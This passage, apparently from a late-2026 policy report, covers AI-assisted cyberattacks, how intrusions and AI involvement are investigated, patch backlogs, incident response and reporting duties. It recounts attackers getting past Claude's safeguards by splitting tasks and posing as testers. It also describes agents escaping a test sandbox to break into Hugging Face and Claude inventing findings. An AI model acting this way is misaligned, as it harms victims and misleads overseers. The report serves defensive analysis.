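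An intrusion can also be mistaken for an ordinary outage. The overload that brought down OpenAI's Artifactory server in July turned out to have been caused by agents that had taken over the server. FinCEN's batch filing channel stopped on November 18, the day Clayton and the others were reassuring the House. Until FinCEN disclosed that it had an intruder, who may or may not have caused the stoppage, a bank could reasonably have blamed another round of bad maintenance.

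The most useful early clue to the cause of an outage is whether anyone was changing the system when the trouble began. If engineers know that a colleague was installing a router at that moment, they have a likely cause and can test it by disconnecting the router. This may be why the White House could say so soon after the ground stop that it saw no indication of a "nefarious act". By L3Harris's account, FAA officials did not start on the installation logs until November 14, so the logs can't have contributed much to that early reassurance.

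A recent change can also be a misleading clue. Companies are patching so often that there is nearly always a recent change to blame, which may help an attacker. An attacker can also tamper with the update itself, so that the change is the attack. Operators hurry most to patch flaws that attackers are already using, so a company that loses service after installing such a patch may have a bad patch, an intruder who got in before it, or both. The witnesses on November 18 said they had seen no sign of adversaries taking advantage of the time that patching requires, but this reflected only what investigators had found so far.

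The evidence may also belong to a supplier, as it did in Osaka. The FAA relied on a network that L3Harris owned, and the two still disagree about the logs. A bank that rents its servers or software has to ask its supplier what went wrong while the supplier's engineers are trying to restore service and hundreds of other customers are asking the same question.

The FAA did not need to know the cause before it acted. According to the agency's account, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, it stopped departures "out of an abundance of caution". That was the right decision whether the cause was a faulty router or a hacker, because controllers with unreliable radar should not take on more planes. Deciding when to resume departures is harder. After a fault, the network is safe once engineers have removed the cause and the traffic has settled, but after an attack they must also be confident that the attacker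 can't do it again.

Mullin has proposed advance notice for major upgrades, which could make the early hours of an outage less confusing. Responders with a list of the changes planned for that afternoon could check those first. Notice of an upgrade that fixes a security flaw would have to go to a fairly small group, since a public announcement would tell attackers where to look. Notice would work least well for emergency patches, which leave little time to notify anyone. Someone would also have to decide which upgrades are major. Duffy's department expected the work in El Dorado to have little or no effect, so it might well have left that router off the list.

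## How to detect an intrusion and establish what AI did in it

If nobody was changing a system when the trouble began, or if undoing the change doesn't help, investigators have to check for an intruder. Most of that work is the same whether or not AI was involved in the intrusion. Working out what AI did comes last and is usually the hardest part, because the best evidence tends to be on a computer the investigators can't reach.

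### From an odd signal to a timeline

Suppose a hospital's security staff notice that the server holding X-rays is sending a lot of data to an address it has never contacted. To recognize this as odd, they need to know what the server normally does. A new employee would find a routine weekly backup to a server abroad just as alarming. One odd signal is rarely conclusive, so they look for others that support it, which is how Hugging Face found its intruder.

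They should also copy the logs, which record logins, requests and commands, to a computer the intruder can't get into. Many systems overwrite their logs after a few weeks to save space, and an intruder with administrator access can edit them.

Then they try to rule out a fault. A misconfigured backup program could explain the transfer, and the quickest way to check is to ask whoever runs the backups. A broken router can flood a network, but a fault is very unlikely to create a new administrator account and log in to it from another country. Finding a fault doesn't end the inquiry, because an intruder may have caused it, as OpenAI's staff found in July.

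Investigators work backward to estimate when the intruder got in. Suppose the X-ray server began sending data on March 20 under a doctor's login. That login first appears from an unfamiliar address on March 12, and the doctor typed her password into a fake login page on March 11. March 11 is then the likely date of entry. But if the logs start on March 1 and the intruder is already active that day, investigators know only that the break-in happened earlier. The date determines which files may have leaked and which backups are safe to restore. Investigators also have to convert every machine's timestamps to one time zone, or they may put events in the wrong order.

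Investigators work forward from the point of entry, following the intruder's logins from machine to machine to build a timeline of what the intruder read, copied and changed. The timeline will have gaps. A log may show that someone opened a patient's file but not whether they kept a copy, and encrypted traffic shows how much data left but not what it was. The timeline should also include failed attempts, because how an intruder reacts to failure is one of the better clues to what kind of intruder it is.

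### Person, program or agent

An ordinary attack program follows steps written in advance. If a password fails, it tries the next one on its list, and it does the same on every machine. A human attacker reads the error message and tries something suited to that machine, but people also mistype commands and need sleep. An AI agent can adapt as a person does, but at nearly the pace of a program and for days on end.

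Investigators look for speed and adaptation together. For example, a command may fail, and two seconds later a different command arrives that addresses the exact cause. If that happens on thirty machines at once, nobody is typing the commands by hand.

This is still an inference, and speed alone is poor evidence of an AI agent. A skilled attacker can prepare scripts that handle the common errors, several people can work at the same time, and anyone who wants to hide an agent can tell it to slow down. Palo Alto Networks (2025) told Congress that attackers stole data in under an hour in one in five of the incidents it handled in 2024. AI agents were much weaker then, so most of those attackers probably worked that fast without them.

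The tools found after an intrusion also don't establish whether a person or an AI agent used them, because both can download the same ones. A well-known network scanner on a hospital's server, for example, shows only that someone or something scanned the network. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' agents relied on standard tools but left distinct traces in the way they operated.

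### What the victim can't see

Victims have difficulty establishing what AI did mainly because the model normally runs outside their network. The attacker's computer sends a request to the model's developer, gets back a command and sends it to the victim's system. The victim's logs contain the command and the address it came from, but they would look the same if a person had typed it. Only the attacker and the developer have the conversation that produced the command.

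Victims can learn more about what AI did in an intrusion when the attacker leaves evidence behind. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortionist who used AI agents to break into a company's network. Investigators from Rubin's Unit 42 found calls to several frontier AI agents running in parallel, structured text files that passed information between agents, and custom scripts that they judged with high confidence were written by AI. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses, and confirmed during negotiations that frontier models had done the work.

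That confession would be weak evidence by itself, since an extortionist wants to seem formidable. The calls to AI agents are much stronger evidence, because a traditional break-in doesn't need them.

The speed is harder to interpret. The attack took less than ten hours, and Cruz and colleagues estimate that human teams would have needed around two weeks. Ten hours alone isn't remarkable, given how fast thieves already were in 2024. The attacker's use of more than 50 known techniques in that time is more telling. The whole account comes from Unit 42, which advertises a service called Frontier AI Defense on the same page.

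### Anthropic's records of the 2025 espionage campaign

A model's developer can see much of what the victim can't. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

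The group had built software that split an attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. One copy might scan a server while another checked whether a stolen password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. This got them past Claude's training long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic caught them because the activity was so sustained, which suggests that a developer who checks requests only one at a time would miss this kind of attack.

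Anthropic concluded that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work in the intrusions, based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to read each answer and type the next instruction. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analyzing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader.

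In the first version of its web summary, Anthropic claimed thousands of requests *per second*, which made the attack sound hundreds of times faster than it was. Anthropic corrected this a day later.

AI was clearly involved, since the requests went to Anthropic's own model. The percentage is much less certain, because Anthropic didn't publish the calculation and the result depends on what one counts. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude works for one to four hours, and a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In its example of robbing a database, Claude works for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is between 1% and 14%, excluding the effort of building the attack software.

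The humans chose the targets, and they approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen logins and the final selection of data to take. According to Anthropic's web summary, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The 80 to 90% figure is a reasonable description of the AI's share of the labor, but it doesn't measure who was in charge.

Anthropic's evidence is also limited because the company can see only the use of Claude, so it would miss any work the spies did with a rival's model. Its records show which commands Claude wrote and what results came back, but the target's own logs are a better guide to whether a break-in succeeded. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting logins that didn't work, so anyone who relied on the notes it kept throughout the campaign would have overestimated the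 damage. The same caution applies to the 80-page report in the Unit 42 case.

Anthropic's Logan Graham later told Congress that such attacks still needed human guidance and could produce errors, but that he expected these limitations to diminish, according to MeriTalk. His prediction about guidance had come true by July 2026, when agents were breaking into Hugging Face without any human directing the attack.

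Other defenders could do little to check the 2025 findings, because Anthropic's report included no technical traces, such as server addresses, that they could look for in their own logs. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company's September 2026 report did include such traces. Anthropic could also cite a Microsoft investigation of one group, which had compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers. Findings from two companies that hold different records are more convincing than findings from only one.

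Readers can't tell from the new report how common AI-assisted attacks are, though. Martin pointed out that it gives no overall figures on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes its cases as the most notable ones the company found, so they are a poor sample of misuse overall.

### Google's evidence from an attack script

In its zero-day case, Google had the criminals' script to examine but reported no record of anyone asking a model to write it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) says criminals planned to use the script in a mass attack. It bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login check, often a code on the user's phone) in a popular open-source system administration tool. The attacker would still have needed a valid username and password.

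Google's analysts had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to develop an exploit for it, based on the script's structure and content. The script was full of textbook-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus. It also gave the flaw a severity score, which the analysts believe a model had made up. Criminals in a hurry have little reason to write any of this, but a model trained on thousands of tutorials may add it by default.

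This is good evidence that AI wrote the script. The evidence that AI found the flaw is less direct. The tool's programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the second login check. Traditional testing software, which looks for crashes and mishandled input, tends to miss a mistake like that because everything appears to work. Either a language model or a person could notice the contradiction by reading the code. If the criminals had found the flaw themselves and asked a model only to write the script, the script could look much the same.

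Google doesn't believe the criminals used its model, Gemini, and it didn't name another. This case would be about as solid as Anthropic's if another developer found the matching conversation in its records. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in June, Google called it the only confirmed case of its kind. "Confirmed" is a little strong for a conclusion that depends so much on writing style. The script may also have been less dangerous than it sounds, since SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with its use.

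Stylistic signs can be evidence that AI was involved, but their absence means very little, because a criminal can quickly delete the notes and the score or ask the model to leave them out. Investigators who rely on style will mostly catch careless users, and they may also wrongly accuse the occasional person who writes very thorough comments.

Some attack tools contain much stronger evidence of AI use. The same Google report covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program with instructions for a language model written into its code. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap. Anyone who takes the program apart can read the instructions, which prove that its makers designed it to use AI. Proving that it did so on a particular phone requires a network log.

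Investigators can't infer from a skillful attack that the attacker used a frontier model. Google told the committee that criminals have used less sophisticated models to find flaws by wrapping them in a "harness", software built to make a model useful for one purpose.

### Customers' agents at the banks

Banks face a version of this problem even without a break-in. *Scoop*, an Axios report of October 22 (Mills, 2026), described unvetted AI agents inside US bank accounts and named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks rushing to contain the risk. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) also reported that banks had detected personal agents operating in accounts.

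If a customer gives an AI assistant her bank password and asks it to pay the electricity bill, the bank sees a correct password and a series of clicks. It sees the same thing if a criminal steals the password and gives it to an agent. The pace of the clicks may suggest software, but the bank can't tell from the pace whose software it is. In June, two industry leaders said this is because banks didn't build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

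Shrivastav (2026), in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts*, relayed that banks also have trouble telling people from agents. "Unauthorised" in the headline presumably means that the bank hasn't approved the agent, since the customer may well have. Some agents may also be going beyond their instructions. For example, a customer's own assistant might pay her bill as asked, then move her savings to avoid a fee, which she never asked it to do. Examining the login won't reveal this, because her instructions are in her conversation with the assistant.

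Separate logins for agents would help. A customer could issue one that lets her assistant see balances and pay up to $200 a month. The bank would then have a record of what she allowed and could refuse anything else. Criminals wouldn't register their agents, but the bank could treat unregistered software with more suspicion once honest users could register theirs. Blocking every suspected agent today would lock out a lot of legitimate customers.

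### The case for automated detection

According to White, Rubin proposes solving the detection problem with AI that can find and contain an attack without waiting for a person. On the day of the hearing, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reported a warning from Palo Alto Networks researchers that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. The company employs Rubin and sells automated detection.

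Support from outsiders is easy to find, but most of it is opinion rather than measurement. For example, in testimony that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published, a venture capital partner made the plausible argument that AI leaves defenders dramatically less time to detect and respond to an attack.

The July incidents provide better evidence on speed. On July 19, agents at OpenAI kept reading stored secrets during the hours between an alert and the staff's first step to stop the tests. A system that paused the tests automatically could have prevented much of that. Hugging Face isn't mainly a security company, and the AI it uses to sort signals did find the attack. But we can't tell from one success how many harmless events the system flags in an ordinary week.

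Because real attacks are so rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the hospital's computers record ten million events a day and an intruder is responsible for ten of them. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real. These false alarms are a nuisance if the system merely ranks alerts for a person to read, but they will cause outages if it cuts off a server after every alert.

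Very little independent public data exists on how often these products raise false alarms, and AI has had mixed results in investigations. METR, for example, called the AI agents it used on the Hugging Face evidence unreliable. A model that invents a stolen password during an attack could presumably also report an intrusion that never happened.

Rubin is probably right that defenders need AI to sort signals and to take small, easily reversed steps, such as suspending one login for fifteen minutes. The case for letting it shut down important systems unsupervised is much weaker. A hospital considering such a product should first test it on the hospital's own traffic, and should ask for the number of false alarms as well as the time to detection. Quick detection isn't enough when people misjudge the alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

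### How strong the evidence is in each event

The grades below are based on public evidence as of December 5, 2026, and cover whether AI played the role described, not how much of the work it did. "Shown" means records or recovered traces tie a model to the event. "Likely" means the physical evidence points to AI but has another reasonable explanation. "Claimed" means someone has said that AI played a role in that event, without evidence that outsiders can check. "Absent" means there is no public evidence that AI was involved, which doesn't prove that it wasn't.

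| Event | Possible role of AI | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Did most of the hands-on work for human spies | Shown | Anthropic's records of Claude's use; the 80 to 90% share is an estimate |
| Zero-day script, 2026 | Helped criminals find and exploit a flaw | Likely | Style and content of the script; stronger for writing it than for finding the flaw |
| Unit 42 ransom case, 2026 | Carried out an intrusion for an extortionist | Shown | Calls to AI agents, files left behind and the attacker's statement, all from Unit 42's account |
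| Hugging Face | Broke in without a human request | Shown | OpenAI's transcripts and matching evidence from Hugging Face |
| Intrusions during Anthropic's tests | Broke into real systems during hacking tests | Shown | Anthropic's records of the test runs |
| Medicare portal | Broke in during a research task | Shown | OpenAI's records; Services Australia confirmed the flaw |
| FinCEN | Any | Absent | FinCEN has not described the method or the intruder |
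| CIA | Helped human attackers | Claimed | Press reports that the hackers were suspected of using Artex |
| Arara and the city of Osaka | Helped human attackers | Absent | No reported finding by the city or its suppliers |
| IwaiCosmo Securities | Helped human attackers | Claimed | A suspicion that Kyodo reported, with no stated source |
| Outages at banks and the NSA | Found the flaws behind hurried patches | Claimed | Secondhand accounts of private conversations |
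| Outlook and Teams outage | Found the flaws behind hurried patches | Absent | Only a general argument about the pace of patching |
| Air traffic ground stop | Found the flaws behind hurried patches | Absent | L3Harris and Duffy both describe a router problem |

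## How to respond when flaws are found faster than they are fixed

A clinic that finds an intruder on its server can act before it knows whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Either way, it has to contain the intrusion, remove the intruder's access, repair the flaw, restore service and check that the repair holds. AI makes this harder mainly by increasing the number of flaws to repair and leaving less time to repair them.

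Attacks can begin soon after flaws are published, as they did in November 2026 with OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On November 8, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, published a large batch of vulnerabilities in the program. VulnCheck also put decoy servers running the flawed program online in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day.

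Over the next 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers stole database credentials and left web shells, small programs hidden on a web server that carry out an intruder's commands. They also installed a backdoor, a hidden way to log in again. Decoys can't show how many real clinics the attackers reached, and the 12 addresses could belong to a few people. But a clinic that planned to patch at the end of the month would have been more than two weeks late.

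### From containment to a repair that holds

Suppose the same attackers got into a real clinic on November 9 and the staff noticed on November 12. The staff should first disconnect the server from the internet and from the clinic's other computers. Until they do, the attackers can keep copying records and moving to other machines. At OpenAI in July, agents kept reading stored secrets for hours after an alert.

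Pulling the server's power plug is quick, but it erases the memory, which may hold the only trace of a program that the intruder never saved to disk. It also leaves doctors without allergy lists and prescriptions in the middle of the day. Unplugging the network cable instead preserves the memory, and warning staff a few minutes beforehand lets them print what they need for the afternoon's patients.

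Next the clinic has to close every way back in by replacing the database credentials and removing the web shells and the backdoor. It is usually better to isolate the server first, then find everything and remove it all at once. If staff delete a web shell as soon as they find it, while the server is still online, the intruder may notice and use the backdoor to install something new. But staff should change the stolen passwords right away, because they may also work on email or another system that is still online.

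The patch does little good until any intruder has been removed. It closes the hole the intruder came through but doesn't remove someone who is already inside, so a clinic that patched on November 12 and went back to work would still have had the backdoor. A hurried patch can also cause an outage, as some banks reportedly found in November. If the clinic needs time to test the patch, it can let only computers in its own building connect to the records program. This is inconvenient for a doctor working from home, but it keeps out most attackers in the meantime.

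To restore service, the clinic should rebuild the server from a clean copy of the software and load the patients' records from a backup. Restoring the full server backup from November 10 might also restore the backdoor. The one from November 8 is safer, but staff would have to re-enter several days of notes from paper. Each extra day spent on precautions is another day without electronic records, which can harm patients. The clinic could restore service in stages, starting with what doctors need most.

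Finally, someone should repeat the original attack on the repaired server and confirm that it fails. The OCC did something like this in February, when the researcher who had reported a flaw in its systems tested the fix. OpenAI's experience in July shows the risk of moving on too soon. Its agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming on the rebuilt Artifactory server. Spending a day trying to break out of the rebuilt sandbox first would have been a short delay, and it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

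### How big the backlog is

Each publicly known vulnerability normally gets an identifier in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). VulnCheck's count for 2026 had reached 100,222 on November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

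Some of the growth in recorded flaws comes from more organizations being able to issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities. It counted 57,883 new entries in the first eight months of 2026. If the trackers count roughly the same way, another 40,000 appeared in the following ten or eleven weeks, more than double the earlier pace. New rules about who can issue identifiers probably can't explain such a sudden jump.

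VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, roughly double the 670 or so for the 2025 total. An operator could in principle ignore the other 98,600. Google has also found that exploitation grew by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

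The 1,400 figure is a rough guide at best. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because easier numbering inflates only the published count. If many of the extra entries are trivial, the percentage can stay flat while attackers exploit more flaws. Old flaws also remain dangerous, and counts of new vulnerabilities leave them out. In the first week of September, the decoys that supply the scoreboard's data were still recording attempts to use flaws published in 2017 and 2018.

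Counts of fixes can also mislead. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, argues that such totals don't give defenders what they need to manage risk, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. These totals also overstate the work of patching, since a customer may get hundreds of fixes by installing one update. But a very large update changes more of the system at once, and a customer who needs only the three urgent fixes may have to install the rest too.

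The gap between finding and fixing flaws is easiest to see in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. On November 2, the ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed to maintainers and 217 as fixed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in total. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%.

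The number of fixes had barely changed since early September, when the ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over the same two months, the number of flaws disclosed to maintainers rose from 2,096 to 5,087, and Anthropic's models added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) partly blames the reports themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanning tools. Volunteers still have to spend time checking reports that turn out to be wrong.

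VulnCheck's criticism is partly unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, far more than before, but the same total of 5,087 flaws. The increase therefore probably comes from a change in how Anthropic counts fixes rather than from four more weeks of patching. Even 629 is only about 12% of the total. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the bottleneck.

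Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers less time to fix a flaw before the company makes it public, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. EconoTimes reports that the 30-day period starts in January 2027. There is a good argument for the shorter wait, since attackers' AI models can find the same flaws and 90 days of secrecy protects users less than it used to. But if maintainers haven't finished the patch by day 30, publication will show every attacker where to look, and the OpenEMR attacks suggest that some will attack within a day. A deadline might push a company with paid engineers to work faster, but it is much less likely to speed up two volunteers who already have 50 reports waiting.

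### How a small operator can rank its repairs

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing which flaws to fix first by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the affected system and the harm to the organization. Many organizations instead patch in order of severity score, a rating from 0 to 10 of how bad a flaw could be. That score is the same for everyone who uses the software, even though exposure and harm depend on where and how each organization uses it.

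Consider a water utility with two technicians. Suppose that 2% of the year's 100,000 flaws are in software that it uses, which makes 2,000, and that the technicians can test and repair ten a week, or about 500 a year. They will never finish. But if attackers exploit 1.4% of the 2,000, only 28 of the flaws will matter this year, and the technicians have ample time for 28. The hard part is knowing which ones. They might rank four invented flaws like this:

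| Flawed system | Severity score | Are attackers using the flaw? | Exposure | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login for staff | 7.5 | Yes | Open to the internet | Intruder reaches the pump controls | Repair today |
| Billing website | 8.1 | Yes | Open to the internet | Customers' details leak | Repair this week |
| Pump control software | 9.1 | Not known | Internal network only | Water supply stops | Keep isolated; repair at the next planned shutdown |
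| Meeting room display | 9.8 | Not known | Internal network only | Very little | Repair when convenient |

If the technicians went by severity score alone, they would fix the meeting room display first and the remote login last. The pump controls are harder to rank. An attack on them would do the most damage, but an intruder would first have to get into the internal network, and a bad patch could stop the pumps just as an attack could. Repairing the remote login also protects the pumps until their controls are patched.

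This ranking works only if the technicians learn in time which flaws attackers are using. They could check CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which grew by 324 entries between the start of 2026 and November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). If they check it every Monday and need two days to test a patch, they will repair a flaw an average of five or six days after CISA lists it. That is fast enough if attackers are slow to pick up a new flaw and few of them use it at first. If attackers start within 24 hours, as they did with OpenEMR, the utility is exposed for most of a week, even if CISA lists the flaw on the first day.

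CISA's list may omit a flaw that attackers are already using. Baines reported that none of the OpenEMR flaws was on it as of December 4, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight of them and had put all eight on its own free list. A clinic that relied on CISA's list would have given OpenEMR low priority. Any such list also depends on someone else being attacked first and noticing.

Faster attackers would hurt the utility sooner than a larger number of flaws. If the exploited share rose from 1.4% to 10%, the technicians would have 200 urgent repairs a year, still well within their 500. But spare capacity over the year doesn't help with a flaw that attackers use on the day it becomes public. Against fast attackers, the technicians should give more weight to exposure, which they can know in advance. They could take the remote login off the open internet, or accept connections only from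 the staff's own laptops, and let low-risk machines such as the meeting room display update themselves. These measures also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Who helps an organization that can't respond alone

This only works if someone is there to unplug the cable. Many small clinics and water utilities have no security staff, so Leiserson wants the government to do this work for them. CISA is the obvious agency to do it. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data company Palantir, to lead CISA. At his confirmation hearing on November 19, LoSapio likened the agency to the 911 emergency line (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

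CISA has far fewer people to take the calls than it had two years ago. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the staff, have left the agency since Trump returned to office. Among them was David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's program for notifying organizations about ransomware. Such warnings are most useful to organizations that have nobody watching their own networks.

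Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in June to refill about 600 jobs at CISA. Acting director Nick Andersen told reporters that by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If all 600 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will still be about 400 people short of its old size. Its latest budget proposal also includes further cuts, which are hard to reconcile with a hiring drive.

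Headcount alone doesn't show what CISA can no longer do, and there is little public evidence on that. In June, Senator Mark Warner asked whether the cuts had weakened support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August, a group of House Democrats asked GAO to study the effects. In September, James Walkinshaw and two other senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA review whether it still has the people, training and certifications it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The review would cover incident response and help for state and local governments. It would be useful, but an agency that has to defend its budget isn't the best judge of its own weaknesses, so a GAO study would be worth having as well.

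LoSapio's testimony did little to fill the gap. When Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether he supported cutting 1,000 people and $385 million from the agency, he said he couldn't comment on its current state because he came from the private sector (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). He could have said whether he thought a cut of that size was wise, even though an outsider can't be expected to know which teams are short of staff. He promised the committee a "gap analysis". Geller (2026), in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, found his answers on how he would restore the agency similarly general.

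LoSapio may not get the chance to do the analysis. At the hearing, he also denied that the US Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Democrats take over the Senate in January, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects aggressive oversight of the CISA cuts then. Hearings could establish what the agency has lost, but they won't help it respond to calls.

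The White House made its case for a smaller federal role in a fact sheet that Medill on the Hill quoted in January. It argued against "micromanaging" technical decisions that individual departments and agencies can make better because they can weigh the costs against their own budgets. That is reasonable for a large federal department with its own security staff, but not for a rural clinic that has none, and it doesn't really explain why CISA needed a third fewer people. Matishak also points to a political motive, since CISA had angered Trump by debunking his claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Mullin's appeal in November to unspecified new technology is too vague to justify the cuts.

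Representative Mace's suggestion that private organizations may need to lead is more persuasive. Companies write the patches and employ many of the experts, and in the OpenEMR case a private company, VulnCheck, saw the attacks and published a free warning while CISA's list had nothing about them. VulnCheck isn't disinterested, because it had published many of the flaws itself and sells security information, but the clinics were still better off with its list.

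Organizations also need people to rebuild their servers, which a list of flaws can't do. Firms such as Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 do this for paying customers, but most of the organizations Leiserson is worried about can't pay. A sensible division would be for companies to find and track many of the flaws, while the government pays for people to help the clinics and utilities that have no one to do this work. The government doesn't have to employ all of those people itself, but it needs enough staff to know who is in trouble and to send someone.

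Senators Cantwell and Rounds want a larger national effort. In an October letter, they urged federal agencies to test AI models more rigorously for security threats, including the ability to escape a sandbox, and to use AI more for defense (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They argued for defensive AI again in November. At the December hearing, Plummer also recommended giving government agencies more access to AI security tools, according to White.

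AI could help a small agency do more. For example, CISA might use it to check which water utilities have a flawed remote login open to the internet, then warn each of them on the day attackers start using the flaw. A utility with two technicians could act on that warning within hours, but one with none would need its software supplier to install the patch or someone from outside to come and do it.

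## Who must be told, and when

CISA can't warn a water utility about an attack that nobody has reported, and in December 2026 most American organizations had no duty to report attacks to it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found that only federal civilian agencies have to report their incidents to CISA. Congress voted in 2022 to make reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure, but the law can't take effect until the government finishes a rule that is now more than a year late.

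Other duties already exist, and they require organizations to tell different people different things. A hospital with an intruder in its network might have to notify its patients and, if it is publicly traded, its investors. It could do both on time without ever telling the maker of the software that let the intruder in.

### Government, victims, investors and software makers

Most of these duties depend on who the victim is and what it lost. Only the state laws on AI developers depend on AI being involved.

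| What is owed | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Federal civilian agencies | CISA | One hour after the agency's security team identifies the incident |
| Major incident report | Federal agencies | Congress | Seven days |
| Incident report | Banks | Their federal supervisor | 36 hours |
| Incident report under CIRCIA (not in force) | Critical infrastructure organizations that the final rule covers | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
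| Safety incident report | Developers of frontier models, under California law | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Notice to victims | Whoever held the personal data | The people whose data leaked | Varies by state; 30 days in California, 60 in Texas |
| Notice to investors | Companies with publicly traded securities | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days |
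| Vulnerability disclosure | Usually nobody, by law | The software's maker, then the public | By custom, often 90 days before publication |

These deadlines allow more time than they appear to, because they rarely run from the moment the intruder gets in. A company has four business days from when it decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. An agency has seven days from when it has reason to think an incident is major. In 2025 the OCC took eight weeks to conclude that its email breach was major.

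State breach laws cover personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, but generally not a company's source code. They require the organization that held the data to give notice, so an AI developer doesn't have to tell anyone under these laws when its agent breaks into somebody else's system.

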